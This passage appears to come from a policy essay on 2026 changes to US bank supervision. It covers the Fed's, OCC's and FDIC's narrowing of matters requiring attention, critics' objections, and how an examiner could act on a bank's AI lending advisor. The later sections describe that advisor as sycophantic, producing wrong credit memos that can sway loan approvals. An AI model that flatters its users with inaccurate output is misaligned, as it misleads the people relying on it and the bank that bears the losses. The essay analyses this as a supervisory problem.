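The Fed's wording comes from *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to its supervisory staff. In the memo, "abnormal" means significant or substantially higher than normal. The memo gives two examples of harm that would clearly be significant: a loss that leaves the bank less than well capitalised, and a large outflow of cash within a short time. Staff may rely on other evidence of harm, but both examples describe a bank in serious trouble.

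The agencies argue that examiners spent too much effort on policies and paperwork. Bowman said the Fed's principles would "sharpen" its focus, Fortune reported. The OCC and FDIC expect banks to deal with the largest risks better if they have fewer minor criticisms to answer, and the OCC estimates that banks will probably save more than $100 million a year. Silicon Valley Bank gives this argument some support, because a bank with 31 open findings and its examiners can both overlook the one that will destroy the bank.

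Opponents draw the opposite lesson from the same failure. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four other senators asked the OCC and FDIC to withdraw their proposal. They objected that examiners would have to wait until harm was likely, and that the agencies had not clearly said how much harm was material (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC*, 2026). They argued that Congress had put such conditions on some of the agencies' powers but not on this one. They also saw no reason to restrict MRAs, which are not enforcement actions.

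Warren wrote again in October, this time to all three agencies. She argued that examiners cannot easily quantify the chance of a cyberattack, and so may be unable to act on a weakness before criminals exploit it (Bracken, 2026, *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*). The OCC and FDIC had already partly answered this objection. They do not require examiners to quantify the probability, and they accept that a serious weakness in a bank's computer systems can qualify.

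They also argue that their standard for MRAs could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem, since anyone could foresee in 2022 that interest rates might rise substantially. That is true of the bank's bonds, but after the bank changed its deposit assumption, its own model showed a much smaller loss. An examiner would have had to discredit the model before she could show that material harm was foreseeable. Until then, her objection would have looked like a complaint about process. The same difficulty applies to any model biased in its owners' favor, because the bias hides the financial risk that the examiner has to demonstrate.

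### A finding about an AI advisor under the new rules

Suppose an OCC examiner learns that a large bank's validators found its AI advisor sycophantic and that the lending division ignored them. To issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), she must first show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The OCC and FDIC declined to list these standards and specify that a bank need not follow best practice. Few banks are known to test for sycophancy, so the bank can argue that no accepted standard requires it. The agencies reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, but an individual examiner would need considerable confidence to do so. Her better argument is that the bank ignored the finding, since few bankers would defend leaving a known fault in a tool that drafts credit memos.

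She must also show that material harm is reasonably foreseeable. The advisor in the earlier example produces about 60 wrong memos a year. If ten of them lead the committee to approve a loan it should have refused, and half of those loans go bad at a cost of $2 million each, the bank loses $10 million a year, or 0.1% of capital for a bank with $10 billion. These figures are invented, but even ten times the loss would leave such a bank well capitalised. Her case is easier to make where a bank is larger or riskier, because the rule then allows a lower threshold and a closer look at individual business lines. A recession would also help her case, because many of the bad loans could then fail together.

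If the examiner cannot meet the standard, she can still make an observation, but the bank can ignore it, much as the division ignored the validator. The bank does not have to respond, tell its board or draw up a plan, and she is not allowed to track whether it does anything. If she returns a year later and finds the advisor unchanged, she cannot turn the observation into an MRA for that reason alone.

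An observation can still affect a bank because examiners can use the facts behind it when they rate the bank's management. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) advises banks to keep tracking observations partly for that reason. A poor rating can restrict a bank's activities and slow its applications for approval. The law firm also points out that state supervisors have not changed their approach, so a state examiner may write a formal finding on facts that a federal examiner would record as an observation. National banks, which include most of the largest banks, have no such state examiner.

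Banks supervised by the Fed have a new reason to test their own AI advisors. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, Fed staff will normally make an observation instead of issuing a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). Without this provision, a bank might avoid tests that could produce evidence against it.

The Fed's rules on repairs fit AI advisors less well. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to close an MRA as soon as the bank has fixed the fault, to rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the fix, and not to check whether it lasts. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet formula, which stays correct once fixed, but a supplier's update can undo a fix to an AI advisor within weeks, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. Examiners can issue a new MRA if the fault returns, but somebody has to notice it first. The Fed will have fewer people to do so, because Bowman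 is cutting its supervision staff by 30%, according to Banking Dive.

The Fed has also restricted horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare the same practice at several large banks. Its deputy director of supervision must now decide that the benefits of each review outweigh the costs. These reviews would be especially useful for AI advisors. If six banks rent the same product, examiners can give all six the same paired questions and see whether the fault lies in the supplier's model or in one bank's instructions and lender profiles. No bank could easily establish this alone.
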